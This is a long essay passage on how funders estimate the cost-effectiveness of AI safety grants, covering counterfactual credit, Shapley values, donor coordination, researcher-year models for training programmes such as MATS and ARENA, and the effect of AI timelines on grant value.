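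Open Philanthropy's model of the handheld lead detector shows how much such guesses can matter. Staff estimated that the grant would produce an average of $3.6 billion a year in the funder's unit of social value. They multiplied this by three guesses: 10% of the credit for developing the method (the rest going to regulators, advocates and others), a speed-up of eight years, and Open Philanthropy's 80% share of the development credit.

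Multiplying 10% by eight and by 80% gives 0.64. Together the adjustments seem to make little difference because the eight years of benefit nearly offset the two reductions. The table shows how the published return of about 6,500 to one changes with different guesses.

| Change | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Credit for the method falls from 10% to 5% | About 3,300 |
| Speed-up falls from eight years to the default of five | About 4,100 |
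| Speed-up falls from eight years to two | About 1,600 |
| Open Philanthropy's share falls from 80% to 50% | About 4,100 |
| Credit of 5%, speed-up of five years and share of 50% | About 1,300 |

The bar at the time was slightly over 2,000, so the grant needed a speed-up of about two and a half years to clear it. Open Philanthropy wrote that most of its models of research and development assume between two and seven years, and that the exact number is "highly debatable". Eight years is above that range, and two would have put the grant below the bar. Open Philanthropy also tested pessimistic inputs, but it published no range for the speed-up, so the test doesn't show whether the grant would clear the bar with a shorter one.

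The 80% share could also lead to double counting. Hickman says that when several funders pay for the same project, staff divide the credit by each funder's share of the cost or, if they don't know what the others paid, by judgement. In the lead-paint model, they divided the benefit by the project's total cost of about $350,000. If another funder paid part of that sum and the 20% reduction was for its contribution, the model accounted for that contribution twice, and the return should have been about 8,100. If the 20% was for earlier work by other people, the calculation was right.

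Judgements about credit can vary widely even within one grant. In one model, Open Philanthropy gave an animal-welfare group 80% of the credit for companies' national commitments on hens and chickens, because the group had led those campaigns. It gave the group only 10% of the credit for global commitments, because the group had run most of the campaigns in a region that accounted for about a tenth of the successes worldwide.

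The 10% credit for the lead-testing method doesn't measure what would have happened without the grant. If regulators were ready to use the method as soon as it existed, the world would have lost the whole benefit for eight years without the grant. A strictly counterfactual estimate would drop the 10% factor and give a return of about 65,000 to one. But the regulators could say the same about their own work, and if everyone involved claimed the whole benefit, the claims would add up to far more than the benefit.

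### Dividing credit with Shapley values

Sempere argues for using the Shapley value to solve this problem. *Shapley values* (2019) illustrates the argument with two donors, Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10 units.

Suppose two donors can either fund a joint project that needs them both and produces 15 units of good, or fund separate projects that produce 10 units each. Each donor has a counterfactual impact of 15 with the joint project and 10 with a separate one. If both try to maximise their own counterfactual impact, they choose the joint project and produce 15 units of good instead of 20.

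A donor's Shapley value is the average of what they add across every order in which the donors could join the project. Whether Alice or Bob gives first, the first donor adds nothing, because $1,000 isn't enough, and the second adds 15. Each donor's average is 7.5, which is less than the 10 from a separate project, so both now prefer separate projects, which do more good in total.

Shapley values always add up to the total benefit, and interchangeable contributors get equal shares. In Sempere's example, Newton and Leibniz each had a counterfactual impact of zero if the other would have invented calculus anyway, but each has a Shapley value of half the benefit. Two AI safety teams that find the same technique at the same time are in a similar position. Shapley values also don't depend on who gave first, so a donor can't claim more credit by waiting to give last.

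Shapley values can still lead to a bad decision when other people have already made their choices. Suppose Bob has sent his $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can complete that project, for a total of 15 units, or fund a separate one, for a total of 10. Her Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the separate one, so she would choose the separate project and do less good. If she compared her counterfactual impact instead, she would correctly choose the joint project. A funder deciding on one grant should therefore predict what others will do and estimate the difference its own money makes. Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit afterwards, or as a rule that several funders agree to follow.

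The estimate also depends on whom the modeller counts as a contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state spends $60 million vaccinating 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000 people. If the modeller counts the government as one contributor, the charity gets credit for half of the extra vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the modeller counts the government as ten necessary agencies, the charity gets credit for only one-eleventh for the same work, and the cost rises to $2.20 each.

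Switching to Shapley values would also make a funder's grants look more expensive. Suppose no other funder would support the invented grant, and that the funder, the research team and the AI developer are all indispensable. The counterfactual cost is $5 million per basis point, but the funder's Shapley value is only a third of the benefit, which raises the cost to $15 million per basis point. The funder can't compare this figure with a bar it calculated from counterfactual estimates.

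### When a contribution matters only past a threshold

Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that ordinary impact estimates fail when benefits are "lumpy", meaning they arrive all at once after enough people have contributed. They imagine a farmer with rocks that take two people to lift. She sees that one worker can't move any rocks, assumes that adding another won't help, and never hires anyone.

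Their main examples are harmful customs that people follow because everyone else does. Families in China bound their daughters' feet for a thousand years, partly because a girl with unbound feet would struggle to marry. Once a large enough minority stopped, the practice ended within a generation. The first families to stop gained nothing or even lost by it, while the family that brought the total to the tipping point set off the change. An evaluator who calculated a campaign's past benefit per dollar shortly before that point would have concluded that the campaign was failing.

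Shapley values can deal with this in principle, but Côté and Steuwer object that calculating them requires knowing what every possible group of contributors would achieve. Nobody knows in advance where the tipping point is, and past campaigns may be too few or too different to help.

This objection applies more strongly to predicting a result than to dividing the credit for one. If 60 interchangeable families have ended a custom, each gets a sixtieth of the credit wherever the tipping point was. But a funder deciding whether to support the campaign needs to know whether 60 families will be enough.

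A modeller can assign a probability to each possible tipping point. If a law would remove 1,000 microdooms and is equally likely to need any number of supporters from 1 to 100 legislators, each new supporter removes an expected 10 microdooms. If the law needs at least 51 votes, the first 50 supporters achieve nothing by themselves. The estimate depends on the modeller's guess about the threshold, so it is much less reliable than one based on past returns from mosquito nets. Côté and Steuwer accept that even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some programmes over others.

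The criticism is about how charities that fight poverty are evaluated, but the problem applies to AI policy too. A campaign for a safety law may achieve nothing for years, but a funder can't conclude from that that the next grant will also achieve nothing.

### Funders who wait for each other

The chance that another funder would have paid depends partly on what that funder expects other donors to do. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to give, they have a reason to support something else instead. Each donor then has an incentive to hide their plans and wait, according to a passage quoted there.

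If two funders each think there is a 90% chance that the other will pay for the invented grant, and ignore what the freed money would do, each attributes only 10% of the result to their own grant. Both then calculate a cost of $50 million per basis point and reject it. The project gets nothing, although either funder's share would have been 100%, at a cost of $5 million per basis point. *Philanthropic coordination*, an EA Forum entry, warns that two donors can leave their shared favourite unfunded in this way while each gives to their second choice.

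Some large funders have considered filling only part of a funding gap so that smaller donors don't withdraw. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that this treats other donors as opponents before they have held anything back. Partial funding could also stop a small project, because half a salary may not be enough for a researcher to leave their job.

Funders can avoid much of this by sharing their plans. In mid-2026, the platform grantmaking.ai opened a $1 million round of grants for reducing existential risk from AI, with most applications public. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* asks applicants to update their pages if they receive money elsewhere during the round. One commenter suggested conditional pledges, which funders would pay only if others pledged enough for the project to go ahead. The reply was that a good applicant could probably find one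 funder to cover the whole amount, since there seemed to be more money available than great applicants.

### New money from AI companies

Much more money may soon be available. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

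Pollard also reports a rough estimate that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Much of it will go to other causes, but 3% of it would be about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026.

Extra money lowers the counterfactual share in two ways. A good applicant is more likely to find another funder, and the freed money goes to something weaker because the best projects are already funded. If the chance of another funder rises from 70% to 90%, and the value of the freed money falls from a half to a fifth, the invented grant's share falls from 65% to 28%. Its cost rises from $7.7 million to $17.9 million per basis point. But a funder with more money than good projects should also accept a higher cost, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean it should reject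 the grant.

Most of this money hasn't arrived yet. Pollard notes that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the value of those shares could fall before then. For an applicant in December 2026, a grant may only bring the project forward by several months. The grant matters much more if the team would break up while waiting.

The new donors will probably not support every kind of project equally. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) predicts that they will favour alignment research, evaluations and practical governance work, and probably give little to groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. A funder with no ties to the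 industry might therefore attribute a low share of the result to its grant for an ordinary alignment project, and a higher share for an organisation that can't or won't take this money.

### What evidence could fix the number

A funder can estimate how likely another funder is to pay by following up on applicants it narrowly rejected. GiveWell had evidence of this kind when it adjusted for alternative funders, because other funders had paid for some of the mosquito-net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation considered but didn't fund.

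Suppose an AI safety funder follows up on 50 such applicants and finds that 35 got the money elsewhere. The best estimate is 70%, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. If the freed money does no good elsewhere, the invented grant then costs between $11 million and $26 million per basis point, so even this survey would leave some doubt about whether it meets the bar. Rejected applicants are also likely to be weaker than successful ones, and other funders may avoid them because of the rejection. The funder could reduce this bias by choosing at random among applications it considers equally good and following up on the ones it doesn't fund.

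To estimate what displaced money would do, a funder can ask other funders which projects they would support next with another $100,000. It should ask what they plan to do with the current application before revealing its own decision, or they may withdraw.

Researchers could check estimated speed-ups against how soon independent teams have produced equivalent techniques. If a second team usually followed within a year, a default speed-up of five years would be hard to defend. Some duplicates never appear, though, because teams stop working on the problem when they see someone else's result.

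A funder has to choose a rule for dividing credit, because no amount of data can show that, for example, regulators deserve 90% of the credit for a testing method and its developers 10%. The funder can compare its grants fairly only if it applies the same rule to all of them and to its funding bar.

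## Valuing training and career grants in researcher-years

Fellowships, courses and career grants are harder to fit into the basic formula than a single research project. When a funder pays for a course, nobody knows what its graduates will work on, so a modeller can't estimate the chance that a particular technique will work or that developers will adopt it. Modellers usually estimate an earlier result, the amount of extra research the graduates will do, and measure it in years of work by a researcher of a stated standard.

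Within a few years, a funder can check much of a researcher-year estimate by looking at who entered the field and what they work on. People who disagree about microdooms can also use the estimate to compare two training courses.

### From participants to researcher-years

The calculation usually has this form:

**researcher-years per dollar = participants × extra chance of entering the field × years worked × quality × relevance ÷ cost**

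The extra chance is how much the grant raises a participant's chance of entering the field, so it captures much of what the counterfactual share measures. Quality compares the participant's output with the standard researcher's, and relevance compares the value of their topic with that of a standard topic.

Suppose the funder of the invented AI safety grant could spend the $100,000 on a course for 20 people instead. The course makes each of them 5 percentage points more likely to enter the field, so it adds one researcher on average. That person works for four years, is half as productive as the researcher in the invented grant, and works on topics half as relevant. The course produces 20 × 0.05 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 researcher-year. A year of research under the invented grant removes 2 microdooms on average, before counterfactual adjustment. At that rate, the course costs $5 million per basis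 point, compared with $16.7 million for the invented grant.

This estimate leaves out the new researcher's pay. If AI safety funders cover it at $100,000 a year, the course and the four years of work together cost $500,000, or $25 million per basis point, which equals the funder's bar. If a university or a government pays with money that would not otherwise have gone to safety, the cost remains $5 million per basis point.

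### The Center for AI Safety's unit

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and runs training programmes, published detailed models of this kind in July 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four student programmes, and a companion model covers events for professionals. Both use the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The standard topic is adversarial robustness, or making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

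The Center weights any work that differs from this standard.

| Feature | Weights |
|---|---|
| Role | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Topic | Adversarial robustness 1, trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) 10, topics with little bearing on safety 0 |
| Ability | Average researcher 1 |
| Date | Each year of delay lowers the value by 20% |

The model multiplies these weights together and adds up the results over 60 years:

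**QARYs per participant = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt**

It then subtracts what the same person would have produced without the programme.

The Center's introductory example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who works from year 2 to year 60. Without the programme, they would have worked on irrelevant topics. Each participant adds 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million. The example applies no time discount. With a discount of 20% a year, the 58 years of work are worth only about 2.9 years today, and the result falls to 2.9 QARYs per $1 million.

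The full student model replaces the 2% with a pipeline. A student first has to pursue safety research seriously, for example through an internship. They may then enter a leading PhD programme, but with or without the PhD, they have to get a job at a strong research institution. The model multiplies the probabilities along each path and weights the jobs at the end. On average, someone who has finished a PhD counts as 0.67 of a scientist.

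### What the models found

The table combines the Center's estimates for students and professionals. The last two rows are baselines in which a funder pays a talented researcher to work on trojans instead of something irrelevant.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
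| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Baseline: a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Baseline: a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

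The estimates change a lot as the Center adds each group of assumptions. For the undergraduate stipends, cost and numbers alone give 560 QARYs per $1 million. Including the career pipeline raises this to 2,600, and including ability and relevance raises it to 18,000. Productivity, people leaving AI and the time discount then lower it to 340. The stipends still look twice as cost-effective as funding a scientist, but a factor of two means little after adjustments this large.

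The weights for relevance matter most. The Center acknowledges that two plausible views of which topics are useful could change a programme's value by a factor of 1,000. When it replaced the trojans prize in the professional model with a slightly cheaper hypothetical prize on power aversion, a topic it rates ten times as relevant, the estimate rose from 390 to 9,900 QARYs per $1 million.

The time discount matters a great deal when a funder compares students with professionals, but less when it compares student programmes with each other, because those all produce researchers at about the same time. At the Center's discount, one research year today is worth six research years eight years from now, when a third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because later work can use better models and ideas, would value a research year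 today at less than a quarter of one then, so the two valuations differ by a factor of about 26.

### Readers' objections

Readers of the student model could not see how one scientist could do 84 years of research in a year. The model gives the scientist a weight of ten for relevance and another ten for ability, because it assumes that the funder can find someone ten times as good as the average scientist. Multiplying the weights gives 100, which small deductions for productivity and delay reduce to 84. The PhD student gets the same two weights, but counts as a tenth of a scientist and is about half as productive, and later years count for less. A rough calculation gives 12.5 years of research over five years, and the full model gives 8.7.

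One reader then looked for the tenfold ability weight in the published code, found every ability setting equal to one, and asked, "Where is the 10x coming from?" That comment is the last on the post and has no reply. The authors had already confirmed that they meant to assume the weight, but it is unclear whether the code applies it as the post describes. If the scientist had average ability, the baseline in the main comparison would fall from 170 QARYs per $1 million to 17, below even the summer course at 19.

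One reader raised a similar question about the conference social. By their count, the model assigns half a QARY to each of about 310 attendees, which depends on the event making their research about 25% more relevant on average. The reader asked for evidence of that effect. The Center had asked practitioners what they believed about participants' research and then adjusted the answers for consistency, a method it describes as not robust. Because socials are hard to expand, the Center did not conclude that funders should pay only for them.

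Another reader wanted to know which inputs came from evidence and which from the Center's own views. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* states that most of the inputs came from other people "following a short moment of thought". The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to comment on the inputs for their program.

The same reader asked whether the results had led the Center to change its own programmes, but the comments contain no answer. The Center had commissioned the models to help it choose between programmes. By the time the results came out, it had already closed the summer course and expected the replacement to be more cost-effective, but it did not say that the model had led to the change. The closest public sign that the models were used comes from another organisation. In April 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) advertised for a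 co-founder to build a new project supporting AI safety groups. Its post linked to the student model, though the link is weak evidence that the estimate affected CEA's decision.

### What AI Safety Camp pays per new researcher

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates the camp's effect by comparing what participants did before and after it. Of 101 people from three online camps, 21 had not published on AI before the camp but did afterwards, not counting their camp project. The investigators excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left 8 who had plausibly changed careers, and settled on an estimate that 5–10% of participants did so.

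A survey gave a less favourable lower limit of 1.6%. Four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal to their move into the field, and the limit (4 out of 249) assumes that none of the 225 people who didn't respond would have agreed. The table shows the cost per new researcher for a camp of 100 people at the lowest and highest budgets the organisers proposed.

| Annual budget | 10% converted | 5% converted | 1.6% converted |
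|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $37,500 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $187,500 |

Arb Research's middle estimates are $12,000 and $30,000. For comparison, Arb found that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for people to improve their skills cost about $53,000 a year. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment and Arb's directors had attended the camp, though the lead investigator, Sam Holton, worked independently.

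In the comments, Holton tried converting the $30,000 into the Center's unit, the QARY. Assuming ten years of work per new researcher gave 333 QARYs per $1 million. A reader pointed out that under the Center's time discount, ten years of work count for much less than ten QARYs, and that engineers count for only a tenth as much as scientists. Holton then discounted the ten years to 4.5 and assumed that half the researchers became scientists, which cut the figure to about 75. A three-year delay before starting would halve it again. Together, these adjustments lower the estimate about ninefold without any new information about the camp.

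Even the lower figures aren't directly comparable with the Center's baselines, because Holton's calculation includes no relevance bonus for the graduates, while the baseline includes a tenfold bonus for its scientist. If the graduates also worked on trojans, 75 would become 750, more than four times the baseline.

### What MATS, ARENA and BlueDot report

MATS, a 12-week fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, has trained about 450 people. MATS reports that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Using 80% in the formula would overstate the program's effect if any of them would have done this work anyway.

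Participants' own accounts suggest that many would have done alignment research anyway. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might otherwise have done that winter, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% the same with a mentor, and 21% a job at a technology company outside alignment. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 10% thought the fellowship had brought their publications forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months.

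Helping someone enter a field sooner is worth much less than bringing in someone who would never have joined. Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 fellows work in the field for the next five years. Crediting the programme with all of their work gives 400 researcher-years. But if 70 of them would have joined six months later anyway and stopped at the same date, the programme added only 35 researcher-years through their earlier start. The other ten, who would not have joined, add 50, for a total of 85.

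ARENA teaches technical skills in a five-week course in London. Its May–June 2026 course attracted 571 applicants, and 26 people finished. According to ARENA, six had full-time jobs in AI safety by the end, but all six had received their offers before the course began. A modeller who counted them would credit the course with jobs it could not have caused. Two other participants were in hiring processes that resulted directly from attending.

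ARENA asked participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. The average answer was 9.6 weeks, 4.6 weeks longer than the course, which implies a saving of about 2.4 working years across 26 people. This could understate the benefit, because someone who would never have finished alone gained more than 4.6 weeks. One participant thought the main advantage was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

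BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, claims that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) points out that BlueDot publishes this figure without defining the roles, stating how many graduates it counted or describing its method. Without these details, the figure is almost useless for modelling.

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed internal investigations of the fellowship. The funder has not published them, so other donors can't use them to set their own inputs.

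### Would someone else have filled the job?

A placement adds a researcher to the field only if the graduate would not have got there without the programme and the employer would not have hired someone equally good instead. Thomas-Walters found that no programme had published anything on the second condition. She found that only 80,000 Hours came close, reporting that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer had not otherwise been considering the person.

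If there is a 50% chance that the hypothetical course's new researcher takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the course produces half a researcher-year in expectation instead of one. The course's cost, excluding salaries, then rises from $5 million to $10 million per basis point.

Responses from MATS alumni support this concern. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 respondents credited the fellowship with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger résumé may mainly change who gets the job. It can also save employers time in finding good people. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni are more likely to respond.

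A funder could test the first condition by comparing the last applicants a programme accepted with the first it rejected, who are probably about equally able. Thomas-Walters suggests checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months later, which is mostly public information. A study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, so programmes the size of ARENA would have to pool their data. To test the second condition, the funder would have to ask hiring managers whom they would have chosen if the graduate had not applied.

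The funder would learn little from the study about the strongest participants. A commenter from ML4Good, which runs training camps, wrote that the best three people in a course often matter more than the other 12 together, and that none of those three would be near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters, replying to another commenter who raised a similar point, argued that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without the course. Both could be right, and the funder would then know how much a programme gains by accepting ten more people but not whether the programme should exist.

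### A career worth 1.7 researcher-years

Hazem's 2026 career model applies the same calculation to one person, a first-year university student choosing between AI safety and earning money to donate. The student graduates in May 2029, and under the model's default forecast, their useful career ends around 2033, leaving 3.6 working years.

In the model, a researcher's first two years count at 30% of average output and the next two at 70%. The total is 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7, or about 1.7 quality-adjusted years, compared with about 15,000 that the field has already done. A counterfactual factor of 30% allows for the chance that someone equally good would have taken the job. The model also includes the assumptions that each doubling of research removes 5% of the risk and that a catastrophe would mean the loss of about 90 billion lives, including future generations. Hazem concludes that the student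 would have to give about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities to do as much good.

The table changes one input at a time and holds the rest of the model fixed.

| Input | Default | Alternative | Equivalent donation per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted years | 1.7 | 3.6, if newcomers match the average at once | $11 million |
| Counterfactual factor | 30% | 10% | $1.7 million |
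| Risk removed per doubling | 5% | 1% | $1 million |
| People at stake | 90 billion | 8 billion, those alive now | $450,000 |
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | 25% | $170 million |

The inputs in the first two rows change the answer by factors of 2 and 3, while those in the last three change it by factors of 5 to 33. The student therefore knows much more about how much research they would add than about what it would achieve. The last three inputs mostly cancel out when the student is choosing between two safety jobs, but not when the alternative is a donation to malaria nets.

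Hazem calls the 30% a judgement call and supports it with figures showing that applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of people working in the field grows 1.25-fold. Hazem takes this as a sign that newcomers are not fully replaceable. But if applicants are increasing faster than jobs, more people compete for each job, which could make any one of them easier to replace.

### Does a researcher-year have a stable value?

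A funder can convert researcher-years into microdooms at a fixed rate only if one year is worth about as much as another. Output is very unequal even among established academics. In the Norwegian university data behind Hazem's weights, the top fifth of researchers produce half of all publications. Each of them publishes 2.5 times the average, compared with 0.3 times for researchers in the bottom half, so a year from the first group produces about eight times as many publications as a year from the second.

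A quality weight solves this only if someone can set it in advance. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior colleagues, in which the two who later did best had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average". A modeller will usually have to give everyone in a course the same weight, based on the average outcome of earlier groups. That average depends on a handful of people, so one small group can make it far too high or too low.

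The value of another researcher also depends on who else is in the field. One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from AI safety research programmes in 2026. Kidd thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. Suppose the field has enough mentors to supervise 1,000 newcomers a year. If a programme trains the 1,001st, that person either goes unsupervised or displaces someone else, and the gain is at most the difference in quality between the two. A grant that frees one experienced researcher to supervise five newcomers could be worth five researcher-years or more, but a funder that considered only the mentor's own time would count it as one.

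Programmes at different stages also complement each other. Holton describes MATS as a next step for many AI Safety Camp alumni, so cost per researcher is a poor way to choose between the two. If both programmes count the same graduate as a new researcher, a funder that supports both will count that person's career twice.

Some graduates will help build more powerful AI instead of making it safer. ARENA selects people it thinks likely to choose safety, because the skills it teaches are useful for both. The jobs table from MATS's 2025 survey has a column for leading AI companies but does not separate their safety teams from the teams that improve their products. The Center's unit gives irrelevant work a weight of zero and has no negative weights, so its models can't show a programme doing harm.

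Suppose a course brings ten extra people into AI, of whom eight join safety teams and two join teams that make AI more capable. If a year of capability work adds as much risk as a year of safety work removes, the ten people together reduce risk only as much as six safety researchers would.

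## How AI timelines change a grant's value

AI timelines are people's beliefs about when AI will become capable enough to pose the main risk. A grant's result achieves nothing if it comes too late, and an earlier date makes it less likely to be ready in time. But an earlier date also makes a result that is ready in time worth more, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then.

### Giving the invented grant a deadline

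The hypothetical AI safety grant pays for one year of research. Suppose developers need another two years to test the technique and build it into their systems, so it starts to reduce risk after three years. If there is a 40% chance that the danger arrives before then, the grant's expected effect falls from 0.6 microdooms to 0.36. Its cost per basis point of risk reduction rises from $16.7 million to about $27.8 million, which exceeds the funder's limit of $25 million. The grant meets that limit only if the chance that the danger arrives first is no more than one in three.

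A modeller who had a deadline in mind when choosing the 25% chance of adoption should apply a smaller discount, because the 25% already accounts for some results arriving late.

The funder could ask for a faster, smaller version. Suppose the team can produce a simpler technique for $50,000, and developers can use it after 18 months. If the 40% chance of being too late builds up evenly over the three years, the simpler technique has a 20% chance of being too late. To pass, it has to remove an expected 0.2 microdooms after allowing for lateness. That requires 0.25 before allowing for lateness, which is 42% of the original 0.6. With the other inputs unchanged, the simpler version would pass with either an 8.3% chance of success or a technique that removes 17 microdooms instead of 40.

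The smaller version can therefore still pass if a change in one input cuts its value by more than half. But a rushed project may get worse in several ways at once. With a 12% chance of success and a technique that removes 25 microdooms, the smaller version would cost $27.8 million per basis point, the same as the slower project.

### Why work counts for more if the danger comes early

With logarithmic returns, an extra year of research is worth less the more research people do in total. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applies this to the date of advanced AI. If AI arrives soon, people will have less time to work on safety, so each year of work makes up a larger share of the total.

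He compared work that would help if AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in 20 to 70 years. His first model multiplies three ratios, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated.

| Ratio | Median guess | Range of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI arrives soon ÷ chance that it arrives later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| How well today's work fits the problem, soon ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
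| Total work done before the deadline, later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so work aimed at an early date came out about three times as valuable, although the researchers considered that date less than a quarter as likely. The result is fragile because the guesses varied widely. Multiplying the lowest guess for each factor gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153.

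The first model assumes that research today has no effect on how much research others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so his second model assumes instead that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially until the deadline. A grant that makes the field 1% larger today then also makes it 1% larger when the danger arrives, however late that is. The third ratio therefore depends only on how much work people have already done on each problem, and the median guess for it was 3. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work aimed at the later date about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models.

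His early period ends in 2035. A modeller who now considers the two periods equally likely would replace 0.22 with 1, and the models would then give 15 and 3. These figures are very rough because the other guesses date from when the field was much smaller, but both models would now favour work aimed at an early date.

### Which work can wait

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the value of work depends on its type and when it is done. Research on a distant danger suffers from what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that it may address the wrong risk or solve a problem that better tools would later make easy. He found it plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

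Other work is more valuable early. A field that changes direction sooner wastes less effort, and people who train sooner have longer to use their skills. Recruiting can also compound, because some recruits bring in others. Ord thought work of this kind could be worth ten times as much if done early. Research that takes many sequential steps also needs an early start, though he was least certain of this.

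His advice to build the field first and leave most specific research until later relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. If a recruiting effort grows by 20% a year, one unit of work becomes about 95 units after 25 years but only 1.7 after three. Nearsightedness also matters less as the danger gets closer, so a funder that expects the danger within a few years has reason to reverse the advice.

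### Averaging over dates

Few forecasters are confident that advanced AI will arrive in any particular year. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting it soon. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years.

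A model should therefore calculate a grant's value for each possible date and average the results, weighted by probability. The table does this for four grants, with only four possible dates to keep the arithmetic short. The PhD student starts useful research after five years and the undergraduate after eight, and each works for up to ten years. The "sooner" column shows the view of someone who expects the danger earlier.

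| Danger arrives after | Chance | Chance, sooner view | Short project, ready in 1 year | Invented grant, ready in 3 years | PhD stipend, useful work in time | Undergraduate course, useful work in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 40% | 60% | In time | Too late | None | None |
| 6 years | 20% | 20% | In time | In time | 1 year | None |
| 12 years | 20% | 10% | In time | In time | 7 years | 4 years |
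| 25 years | 20% | 10% | In time | In time | 10 years | 10 years |
| **Average** | | | **100%** | **60%** | **3.6 years** | **2.8 years** |
| **Average, sooner view** | | | **100%** | **40%** | **1.9 years** | **1.4 years** |

The median date in the first view is six years away. If a modeller uses only that date, the invented grant is always in time and costs $16.7 million per basis point, while the undergraduate course is useless. Averaging over all four dates raises the grant's cost to $27.8 million per basis point and gives the course 2.8 years of useful work per new researcher.

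These averages include only the chance of being too late. To include the second effect, suppose the total work on the problem doubles from each date to the next, so a contribution is worth half as much at each date as at the one before. Moving to the sooner view then changes the value of each grant as follows.

| Grant | Change from lateness alone | Change from both effects |
|---|---|---|
| Short project | None | Up 28% |
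| Invented grant | Down 33% | Down 21% |
| PhD stipend | Down 47% | Down 43% |
| Undergraduate course | Down 50% | Down 50% |

Shorter AI timelines raise the value of the short project and lower the value of the other three, most of all the course. The second effect also means that missing the earliest date loses more value, because a technique would have been worth most then. Under the first view, a three-year wait reduces the invented grant's value by 40% if all dates count equally, but by 70% if early dates count for more.

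This also weakens one of Ord's arguments for slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a 1 in 5 chance transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80% of its value. It would keep less if books matter more when the danger comes early, though Ord acknowledges that neglect can sometimes matter more than the chance of being late. He guesses that if an option taking 5 to 10 years looked best before considering timelines, it would still be best about half the time.

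### Forecasts in late 2026

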